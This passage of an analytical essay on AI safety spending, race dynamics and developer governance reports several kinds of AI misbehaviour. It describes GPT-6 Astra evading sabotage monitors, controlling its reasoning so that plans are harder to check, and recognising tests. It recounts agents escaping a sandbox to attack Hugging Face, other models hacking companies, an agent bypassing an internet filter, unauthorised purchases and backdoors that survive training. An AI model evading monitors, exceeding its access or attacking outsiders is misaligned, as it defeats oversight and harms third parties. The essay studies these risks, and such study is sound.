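More recent studies confirm that capability is a poor guide to safety, but their results differ on the direction of the relationship. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 10% between models' general ability and their safety. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared larger and smaller versions of Google's Gemini on a scale where higher means more sycophantic. The larger model scored 1.94 and the smaller one 1.71 in generation 2.5, but 1.46 and 1.53 in generation 3.0. Sycophancy had fallen in both sizes, and the larger model was no longer worse. The link between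 capability and sycophancy in Ren and colleagues' data is therefore not inevitable.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of these, R-Judge, measures how well a model identifies unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. A model that labelled every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models tested on the main score. That score had a 76% correlation with general knowledge, while the ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of only 16%.

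Across 18 models, the correlation between recognising harmless records and refusing harmful tasks was 2%, although an early comparison of seven models had also seemed to show a trade-off, with a correlation of −64%. More knowledgeable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −44% between knowledge and good behaviour. But this result comes from 21 models, so the correlation could also shrink in a larger sample.

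Safety benchmarks also often rank the same models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability ranked models similarly, while those for refusal, safety detection or bias often did not. A regulator's choice of safety score as its standard could therefore affect which developers it favours. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked, now publishes a separate risk ranking based on six tests, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

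### Safety work on larger models

Whether a developer can keep the same safety share as its models grow depends on how quickly the work needed to control each risk grows. Canale models the work needed to hold a risk at a fixed level as

B = aNᵅ,

where N is the size of the model, a sets how much work the risk requires, and α sets how fast that work grows. If α is below 1, the work grows more slowly than the model. If it is above 1, the work takes up a growing share of any budget that rises in proportion to N.

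Using public data on small text classifiers, Canale estimated an α of 0.60 for training them to resist attacks, so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much of this training. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes. Both estimates suggest that scale helps, although α rose towards 1 among the larger models. The estimate for sycophancy, 0.89, was too uncertain to show whether scale helps.

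Canale also tested backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. When the researcher knew the trigger, training on a few hundred examples or fewer removed them. When the training did not target the trigger, the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes. Removing a fault may thus be very easy or extremely hard, depending on whether the developer knows what to look for.

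Extrapolating from small models can also underestimate the total work. Suppose that for a small model, one risk takes 10 units of work with an α of 0.5, and another takes 1 unit with an α of 1.2. Near that model's size, total work grows as if α were about 0.56, so a developer would expect to need about 540 units for a model 1,000 times as large. It would actually need about 4,300, because work on the second risk grows much faster. Canale makes no claim about which values hold for frontier models, so these results don't support a particular safety share. But they suggest that a fixed percentage written into law could become too low for some risks and wasteful for others.

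### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one internal test in which Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did office tasks in email, web browsers and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and offered many ways to go wrong, but every task had a safe solution. Sol caused a misaligned outcome, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra did so in 3.4%. In the tests for unauthorised transactions, the rate was 38.0% for Sol and 6.8% for Astra.

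By default, users get a version with written instructions about when to ask for approval. With these instructions, the overall rate fell from 8.0% for Sol to 3.0% for Astra, so users get a smaller improvement than the one in the headline figures. The instructions alone cut Sol's rate by more than half without any retraining, though users presumably have to approve more actions as a result.

Astra is also more capable. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, up from 37.3% for Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reported that the score rose from 65.7% to 72.6% and that tasks took about 40 minutes instead of 75.

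Safety and capability therefore improved together on these tests, but that does not mean the tax was zero. If Astra would have scored 65% on Terminal-Bench without its safety training, the tax would be about 7 points, even though the released model beat Sol by more than 20. Only OpenAI could compare Astra with and without that training, so an authority that wanted to measure the tax would need access to unreleased versions or to the company's experiments. A new model also does not always behave better than the last one. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended.

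Astra's written reasoning, or chain of thought, became harder to monitor. Developers use other models to check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but Astra's is often shorter and leaves out the evidence those models need. OpenAI also tested whether models could follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When Astra was told not to think about a question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. A model with this much control over its reasoning could more easily hide a plan from its overseers.

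Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to secretly sabotage the company's systems. A highly sensitive monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught almost every attempt. Monitors with access only to actions did better on Astra than on Sol, so some kinds of oversight became easier.

OpenAI does not know why Astra gained this control, but found that it rose along with the ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. If that ability is the cause, keeping reasoning easy to monitor could require giving up some capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company now monitors all of Astra's external tool use, at "significant compute cost". This compute is part of the alignment tax, but it doesn't appear in the model's test scores.

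One training investment thus made Astra behave better on OpenAI's tests but made its reasoning harder to check. A regulator would have counted Astra as progress if its rules required fewer misaligned outcomes, but as a step back if they required readable reasoning. OpenAI had to weigh the two when it decided to release the model, and a higher safety share would not have determined how much of one kind of safety to give up for the other.

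### Costs and dangers that tests miss

None of these tests measures what is lost by delaying a release. Astra would get the same score on Terminal-Bench whether OpenAI released it in September or November.

Tests of ordinary size also reveal little about rare catastrophes. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, but found neither model pursuing a broader misaligned plan. Even if the tasks were representative and the monitor never missed such a plan, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that did a million tasks a day would pursue such a plan about 55 times a day.

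Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this recognition in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check works only if models write down their suspicions. The monitor also relied on written reasoning to identify misbehaviour, so some of the fall in flags could reflect missing evidence. The office test is less prone to this problem because a leaked file or an unauthorised purchase is visible without the reasoning.

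Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found signs of test awareness in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Tests by OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave different impressions of how Astra behaves when it can't solve a difficult hacking exercise. OpenAI planted a tempting target outside the assigned task, and Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. AISI simulated exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated,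 and AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. AISI's test exaggerates the danger if Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, but other tests understate the danger if Astra behaves well in them because it suspects that someone is watching.

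## Experiments and opinion surveys

How much a developer puts into safety also depends on how its managers respond to rivals, and researchers can't learn this by testing models. They also can't randomly assign the boards of frontier companies to different levels of danger, so they have put volunteers in simplified races.

### Paid volunteers in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each participant played a company racing one anonymous rival to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development and then saw the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected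 length was nine rounds.

The players earned units worth 2 pence each. In each round, each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won a much larger prize of 100 units, which the two split if they tied.

But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds would have a 40% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race faced no such risk.

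About 28% of the recruits did not finish, mostly because they ran out of time. The main analysis covers 338 people and leaves out their first-round choices. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the payoffs, show each player's expected earnings if both always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Players | Average share of Unsafe choices | Units each if both always choose Safe | Units each if both always choose Unsafe |
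|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

People chose Unsafe more than half the time in every group, even where both players would have lost almost all their earnings by always choosing it. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

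One reason may be that a player could win without taking much risk. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move won the race by half a step. In a nine-round race, that move carried only a 10% chance of a setback, even in the 90% group.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe more often than those in the other groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. But 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was not statistically significant in the main analysis, which controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

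A rival's last move was a better predictor. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. In the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, the association was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

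The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is less robust. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe. The p-value, which is the probability of an association at least this strong if there were no real one, was 0.048 when the analysis included each player's first choice and 0.113 when it did not. Only the first result meets the usual threshold of 0.05. In the same estimates, players who had just chosen Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

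Volunteers are a poor substitute for a company's board. They had about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of at most £5, whereas a board has months, expert advice and duties to investors. It is unclear whether those differences would make a board more or less careful. The experiment also left out the central danger in the race models, because a setback hurt only the winner. Players risked only their own money, so their choices don't show how willing they would be to endanger others. And because every player had a rival, the experiment can't show how much of the haste was due to competition.

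The finding that people match what a rival does is the most likely to carry over to AI developers, because experimenters have often found the same in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. If managers behave this way, visible restraint or haste by one developer could encourage the same in others.

### Role-playing the race

Role-playing games come closer to real decisions because players can negotiate, spy and break promises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two representing states, such as the United States and China, and two representing technology companies. Each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions and decided how to spend its research effort, without knowing what the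 others would do. Teams could also keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decided the outcome.

The companies usually ended up racing. They often stressed safety when talking to governments but gave it low priority in their own plans. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when a government imposed it, by partnering with companies or nationalising them. Even then, players struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. But government players were rarely good at setting the pace, since their policies tended to be slow and reactive.

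Players were often knowledgeable. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and four sessions were for AI companies. But the designers built the game around a race and meant it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the races that broke out are unsurprising. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on players' actions, including how safe an advanced system turned out to be, and then drew the lessons themselves. They filled in a standard record for only 17 sessions. The games are therefore more useful for identifying ways an agreement might fail than for estimating how often one would.

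### What Americans want

Opinion surveys can reach people who have no part in the AI race but would share its consequences. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *Americans and AI 2026* that 63% said too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% about right, while 16% were not sure. They also found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, a figure some accounts wrongly give as the share who said AI was advancing too quickly.

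*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reported that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast and 2.5% thought it was too slow. Unease has probably grown since then, although comparing two separate surveys can't show exactly how much.

Gallup asked about the trade-off more directly in a poll that Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) dates to September 2025. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported that 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Majorities in both parties chose the rules, although 79% of Americans also thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries.

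Gallup combined two concerns in one question and did not ask which rules people had in mind. People who worried only about companies leaking personal data had good reason to join the 80%, and there may be many of them, since Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure. However, a poll with a simpler question got a similar result. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reported that 77% of respondents to a 2025 Axios Harris survey wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower.

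When Gallup asked who should write the rules, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together and 16% would let each company write its own. The figures add up to more than 100%, so some people picked more than one answer. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) instead asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between government-led and company-led safety standards, and they preferred government-led standards by 62% to 24%. They also preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%, though only 50% of voters under 35 preferred required review.

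Both polls found little support for letting each developer decide alone. They found different levels of support for developers deciding jointly, perhaps because Gallup let people support industry rules and government rules at once. Voters who wanted companies to draft common standards and officials to enforce them could not say so in response to the AI Policy Institute's question.

People can also want the government to act without trusting it to act well. In Pew's survey, 67% of adults doubted the government's ability to regulate AI, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. The public seems to prefer that a third party test AI systems. In Gallup's poll, 72% wanted independent experts to test them before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company.

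Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative offered. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reported in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. The AI Policy Institute found that respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

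The AI Policy Institute also tried eight wordings of a question about federal oversight. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, so majority support doesn't depend on one loaded question. But the respondents came from panels that people choose to join, and the stated margin of error of 4.2 percentage points may not capture how those people differ from other voters.

All these polls surveyed only people in the United States, so they can't show what people elsewhere want, even though many of those people would share the risk. American voters also seem less united about international rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported coordinating with other countries on standards and 26% opposed it.

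### How much safety the public would buy

The polls are good evidence that most Americans want someone outside each company to set rules, and that they say they would accept some delay in return. They give almost no guidance on how long a delay. Gallup's 80% would include both someone willing to wait six weeks for a better-tested model and someone willing to wait ten years. Respondents did not have to choose what share of spending should go to safety or what chance of disaster is acceptable, and few people outside the companies know what developers spend on safety now.

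Counting supporters also leaves out how strongly people feel. Suppose eight people would each pay $10 for a month's delay to run more tests, and two patients waiting for a new treatment would each pay $100 to avoid it. The delay would win a vote by eight to two, but its supporters would pay a total of $80 for it and its opponents $200 to stop it. The delay is not worthwhile under Samuelson's condition, which adds up what everyone would pay. It would be if the eight supporters valued it at $50 each. Gallup's question would show 80% support in both cases.

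Pollsters could better measure what people would give up for safety by asking about a specific sacrifice, such as an extra $5 a month for an AI subscription or a year's wait for a medical tool, and varying its size between respondents. Respondents wouldn't have to make the sacrifice, so they might overstate what they would accept. They would also need some idea of what the money or delay would achieve, which experts dispute. A citizens' assembly of the kind Landemore proposes would at least give its members time to hear that dispute before answering.

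### The employees' letter

In "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter, people inside the companies asked the US government to help develop tools to set the pace of AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the letter doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told her that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later. The request does not specify who would use the tools or what pace they should choose.

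The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Some had jobs far from research, such as recruiting and sales.

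On the first day, a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the public list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic accounted for 533 signatories, or 47%, followed by OpenAI with 330, Google with 191 and Meta with 62. Google is much larger than Anthropic but supplied about a third as many signatures, so the list doesn't reflect the industry's workforce. The company figures include 267 people, nearly a quarter of all signatories, who withheld their names.

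The signatories chose themselves, so the list can't show how many colleagues read the letter and disagreed, agreed but feared for their careers, or never saw it. Some may have signed because their bosses had. Asking 200 randomly chosen employees in confidence would reveal more about typical opinion than collecting another thousand signatures.

Management as well as staff was involved in the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to chief executive Sam Altman, who had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Executives' involvement makes the letter weaker evidence of what ordinary employees think, but stronger evidence that some of the people who now set the pace of development would accept outside help in controlling it. It doesn't show that they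 would accept a particular limit, or an authority that could impose one against their wishes.

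## What developers chose when the decision was theirs

Executives who want outside help in slowing AI development can already slow it at their own companies, and several did in 2026. How much they slowed it depended on who could overrule them and what they stood to lose from a delay.

### Who can overrule management

At OpenAI, top executives control access to compute. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), researchers must apply to them for computing "credits" before starting a project. People close to the company said that researchers outside language models often got none, or too few to test an idea. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent tests, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, denied that long-term research had suffered and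 said it still received most of the company's compute. Neither account shows how much compute goes to safety, because long-term research includes much capability work.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove the directors of the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the Foundation's safety and security committee can demand extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not investors' returns. These powers are strong, but the committee depends on management to tell it what a model can do.

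Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, so it had to describe its power structure to investors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe the powers each body has, according to the company's filings.

| Body | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | Cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, and has no vote on most other matters |
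| The seven co-founders, through one special share | Cast 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | Do not elect the Trust's directors |
| Public shareholders | Cast 49.9% of the votes on the same matters | Cannot outvote the founders |

The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. If they thought a training run too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected to intervene, or replace those directors, because they could not cancel the run themselves. The founders each have one vote on how to use their special share, so four people can decide a shareholder vote even if every public investor disagrees.

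The Trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's rules. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The board has a separate safety and risk committee, whose members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

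Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with its stated mission of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic warned investors in a filing that some decisions may therefore hurt its finances and share value, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests, so non-shareholders harmed by a model cannot use it to make the directors more careful.

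Investors without a majority can still sell their shares, which makes it harder for a company to raise billions more. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and argues that frontier developers have to outpace competitors to earn a profit on it. Anthropic's founders also have a personal interest in the share price. Together they held about 1.7 billion ordinary shares at the end of September, including some options, worth roughly $180 billion at the closing price on 30 November. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens this incentive but does not remove it.

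### Promises with exits

A safety framework could bind management more tightly than a general duty to the public, because its rules are more specific. But both OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of their promises depend on what rivals do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI has to announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, sums this up as a rule that lets OpenAI cut corners when someone else does. The clause is narrower than that because of these conditions.

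The best argument for the clause is that if a criminal can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's refusal prevents little harm and mainly inconveniences honest customers. That argument does not apply to a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because a second poorly controlled system adds its own danger, however careless the first developer was. Even for misuse, the clause leaves OpenAI to judge whether the overall risk has risen, and OpenAI would lose customers by deciding that it had.

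Anthropic's promises have also changed. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it sorted models into levels of danger and promised to define level 4 before its models reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the policy then in force did not fully define level 4. Anthropic replied that the policy did set capability thresholds for that level, and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. But the original promise also covered tests for early warning of the next level, which the new policy did not describe in detail.

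Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, made a larger change. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what its rivals did. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Race models offer some support for this change. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone reduces danger only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. A pause by a company with no lead might also leave a less careful rival in front. But the new condition lets Anthropic keep going when the race is closest, which is when those models predict the most danger. A promise to hold back can also persuade rivals to do the same only if they believe it, and they have less reason to believe a promise the company can rewrite whenever keeping it becomes expensive.

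### Compute, people and money

Chen told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that OpenAI had shifted 5 to 10% of its compute to safety. The resulting safety share depends on how much compute safety received before. An extra five percentage points would double a 5% share but increase a 20% share by only a quarter.

OpenAI's earlier pledge is a reason for caution about such figures. In July 2023 the company promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team, which was to spend four years working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both of its leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported that it never received the promised amount. The pledge also covered only compute secured by July 2023, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be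 just 2% of it.

Anthropic has described its own shift mostly in terms of staff. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run models. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were following in late November. Such transfers shrink the capability teams as well as enlarging the safety teams. But Anthropic did not say how many employees already worked on safety, so outsiders cannot calculate the new share of staff who do.

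Some of this work serves Anthropic's own interests. The company has set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithms. Before using a major algorithmic improvement in training, Anthropic also assesses whether it would make models less safe or harder to monitor. If the company gives up a profitable improvement because of those risks, it sacrifices more for other people than it does by protecting its own property.

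In its filing, Anthropic tells investors that its culture makes safety and capability "mutually reinforcing", but it also warns that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Both can be true, because a developer may first find safety work that also improves its product, and then reach measures that only slow its progress and reduce its sales.

Safety can also help a company hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He claims that once a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field.

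thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that recruits may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts talent. A more serious objection in the same essay is that Anthropic's best practices may still fall far short of what powerful AI requires. In that case, rivals could copy all of them and remain unsafe, while the contest for the lead made everyone faster.

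### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when a group of agents escaped from their sandbox and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful research prototype, according to Inc. Russia. The agents used stolen credentials and a chain of software flaws, including a previously unknown one on Hugging Face's servers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible.

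METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, later investigated the agents' behavior. It found that about 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI had decided what to test, which models to use and how securely to contain them. Hugging Face had no part in those choices, but its staff had to find the intruder and work out what it had done, at first without knowing where it came from.

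A developer could reasonably, from its own point of view, have chosen weak containment. Suppose, using invented figures, that a better sandbox costs $3 million and makes a breach ten percentage points less likely. A breach would cost the developer $20 million and the company it hits $30 million. The better sandbox then saves the developer an expected $2 million, which is less than it costs. It saves the two companies an expected $5 million in total, so it is worth building if both losses count. OpenAI may instead have made a mistake, and no public evidence shows that anyone there weighed the cost of containment against the danger to outsiders.

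OpenAI did bear some of the consequences. It faced worldwide publicity, and it stopped training one of the models involved while it strengthened the sandbox. Such consequences give a developer more reason to be careful next time, but they reached OpenAI only because Hugging Face noticed the attack and the companies traced it to its source.

Other cases came to light more slowly. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August and attributed it to a misconfiguration during tests by an outside security company. On 18 September, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about the attacks. A developer that expects a victim not to notice, or not to learn who was responsible, has much less reason to pay for containment.

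In all four cases, the harm happened while someone was testing what a model could do. Developers count such tests as safety work, and a regulator that required a higher safety share would probably count them too. A company could therefore raise its safety share by running more hacking tests, which could expose strangers to more danger unless the company also spent enough on containing the tests.

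### What OpenAI paused and what it released

The next pause was a broader one, announced by OpenAI on 18 August. It halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models the company intended to deploy. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned frontier run also remained on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

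Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Rodriguez says OpenAI released it even though testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe. She probably means Apollo Research, which had concluded only that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also had other tests, in which Astra behaved better than its predecessor.

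The decision therefore depended on the standard of proof. An inconclusive test is a reason to wait if a developer has to show that a model is safe, but not if it may release the model unless tests show a serious problem. OpenAI's management decided which standard to apply, and it would have borne the commercial cost of waiting. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 6 September, three days after the release began, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no developer should keep scaling at maximum speed.

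Later that month, OpenAI paused again. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the filter meant to block its internet access and sent questions to another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. AP linked the pause to earlier incidents in which the company's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

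News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had also halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company's own researchers had raised concerns, and that OpenAI needed to balance the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Tests of this model had found a problem, whereas Apollo's tests of the earlier Astra had only failed to rule one out. The two decisions are consistent with a policy of holding back a model after seeing it misbehave, but not because of uncertainty alone. Two decisions are too few to establish that OpenAI has such a policy, and its managers may have become more cautious during September.

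### Anthropic's delay

In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker* from Tech Trenches, a newsletter sceptical of the company's motives.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining of Anthropic's next model would start in January instead of November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that no particular security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. OpenAI's pauses in July and September had followed incidents, so this delay was unusual because it was preventive, if Amodei's account is right. Anthropic also chose to delay after dropping its old pledge to pause, which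 suggests that a company's written safety framework is a poor guide to what it will do.

The company had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until the classifiers that detect misuse improved, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic restricted internal use of one model while tests continued. Amodei called the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic still released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models for sale on 9 November, and its smaller research projects are continuing during the delay.

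Amodei considers six weeks substantial because only a few months usually separate the top US developers, and their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months. By those figures, Anthropic risked an eighth to a quarter of the American lead over China, assuming no other US company filled the gap.

Anthropic had invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. A few weeks before the announcement, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. If Anthropic made one unit of progress a month last year and makes two a month now, it would make about 21 units in a year even after losing six full weeks to the delay, compared with 12 the year before. The real loss is probably smaller because other research continues. The delay therefore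 offsets only a small part of the acceleration, although METR's estimate may not apply to research that requires more judgement.

At twice the speed, however, Anthropic gives up as much progress by waiting six weeks as it would have made in 12 weeks a year ago. But if the extra time allows it to fix a serious fault before training starts, the benefit could be large even though development remains fast.

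Anthropic's 14-day rule addresses the acceleration more directly, because it delays using a new model to build its successor. During the wait, staff can examine the model and use it for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

How much work Anthropic loses during the two-week wait depends on how much better the new model is at research, since the old one remains available. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the company loses 2.8 days of work at the old pace. If it would make research three times as fast, the loss is 28 days. The loss therefore stays small as long as each model helps only a little more than the last. It becomes large if a model can do most of the research alone, and two weeks may then be too short to find out whether to trust the model. Anthropic may also be most tempted at that point to shorten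 the wait or to describe borderline research as safety work.

Amodei and Pachocki both want limits that would bind the whole industry, which would remove some of that temptation.

### What a pause can prove

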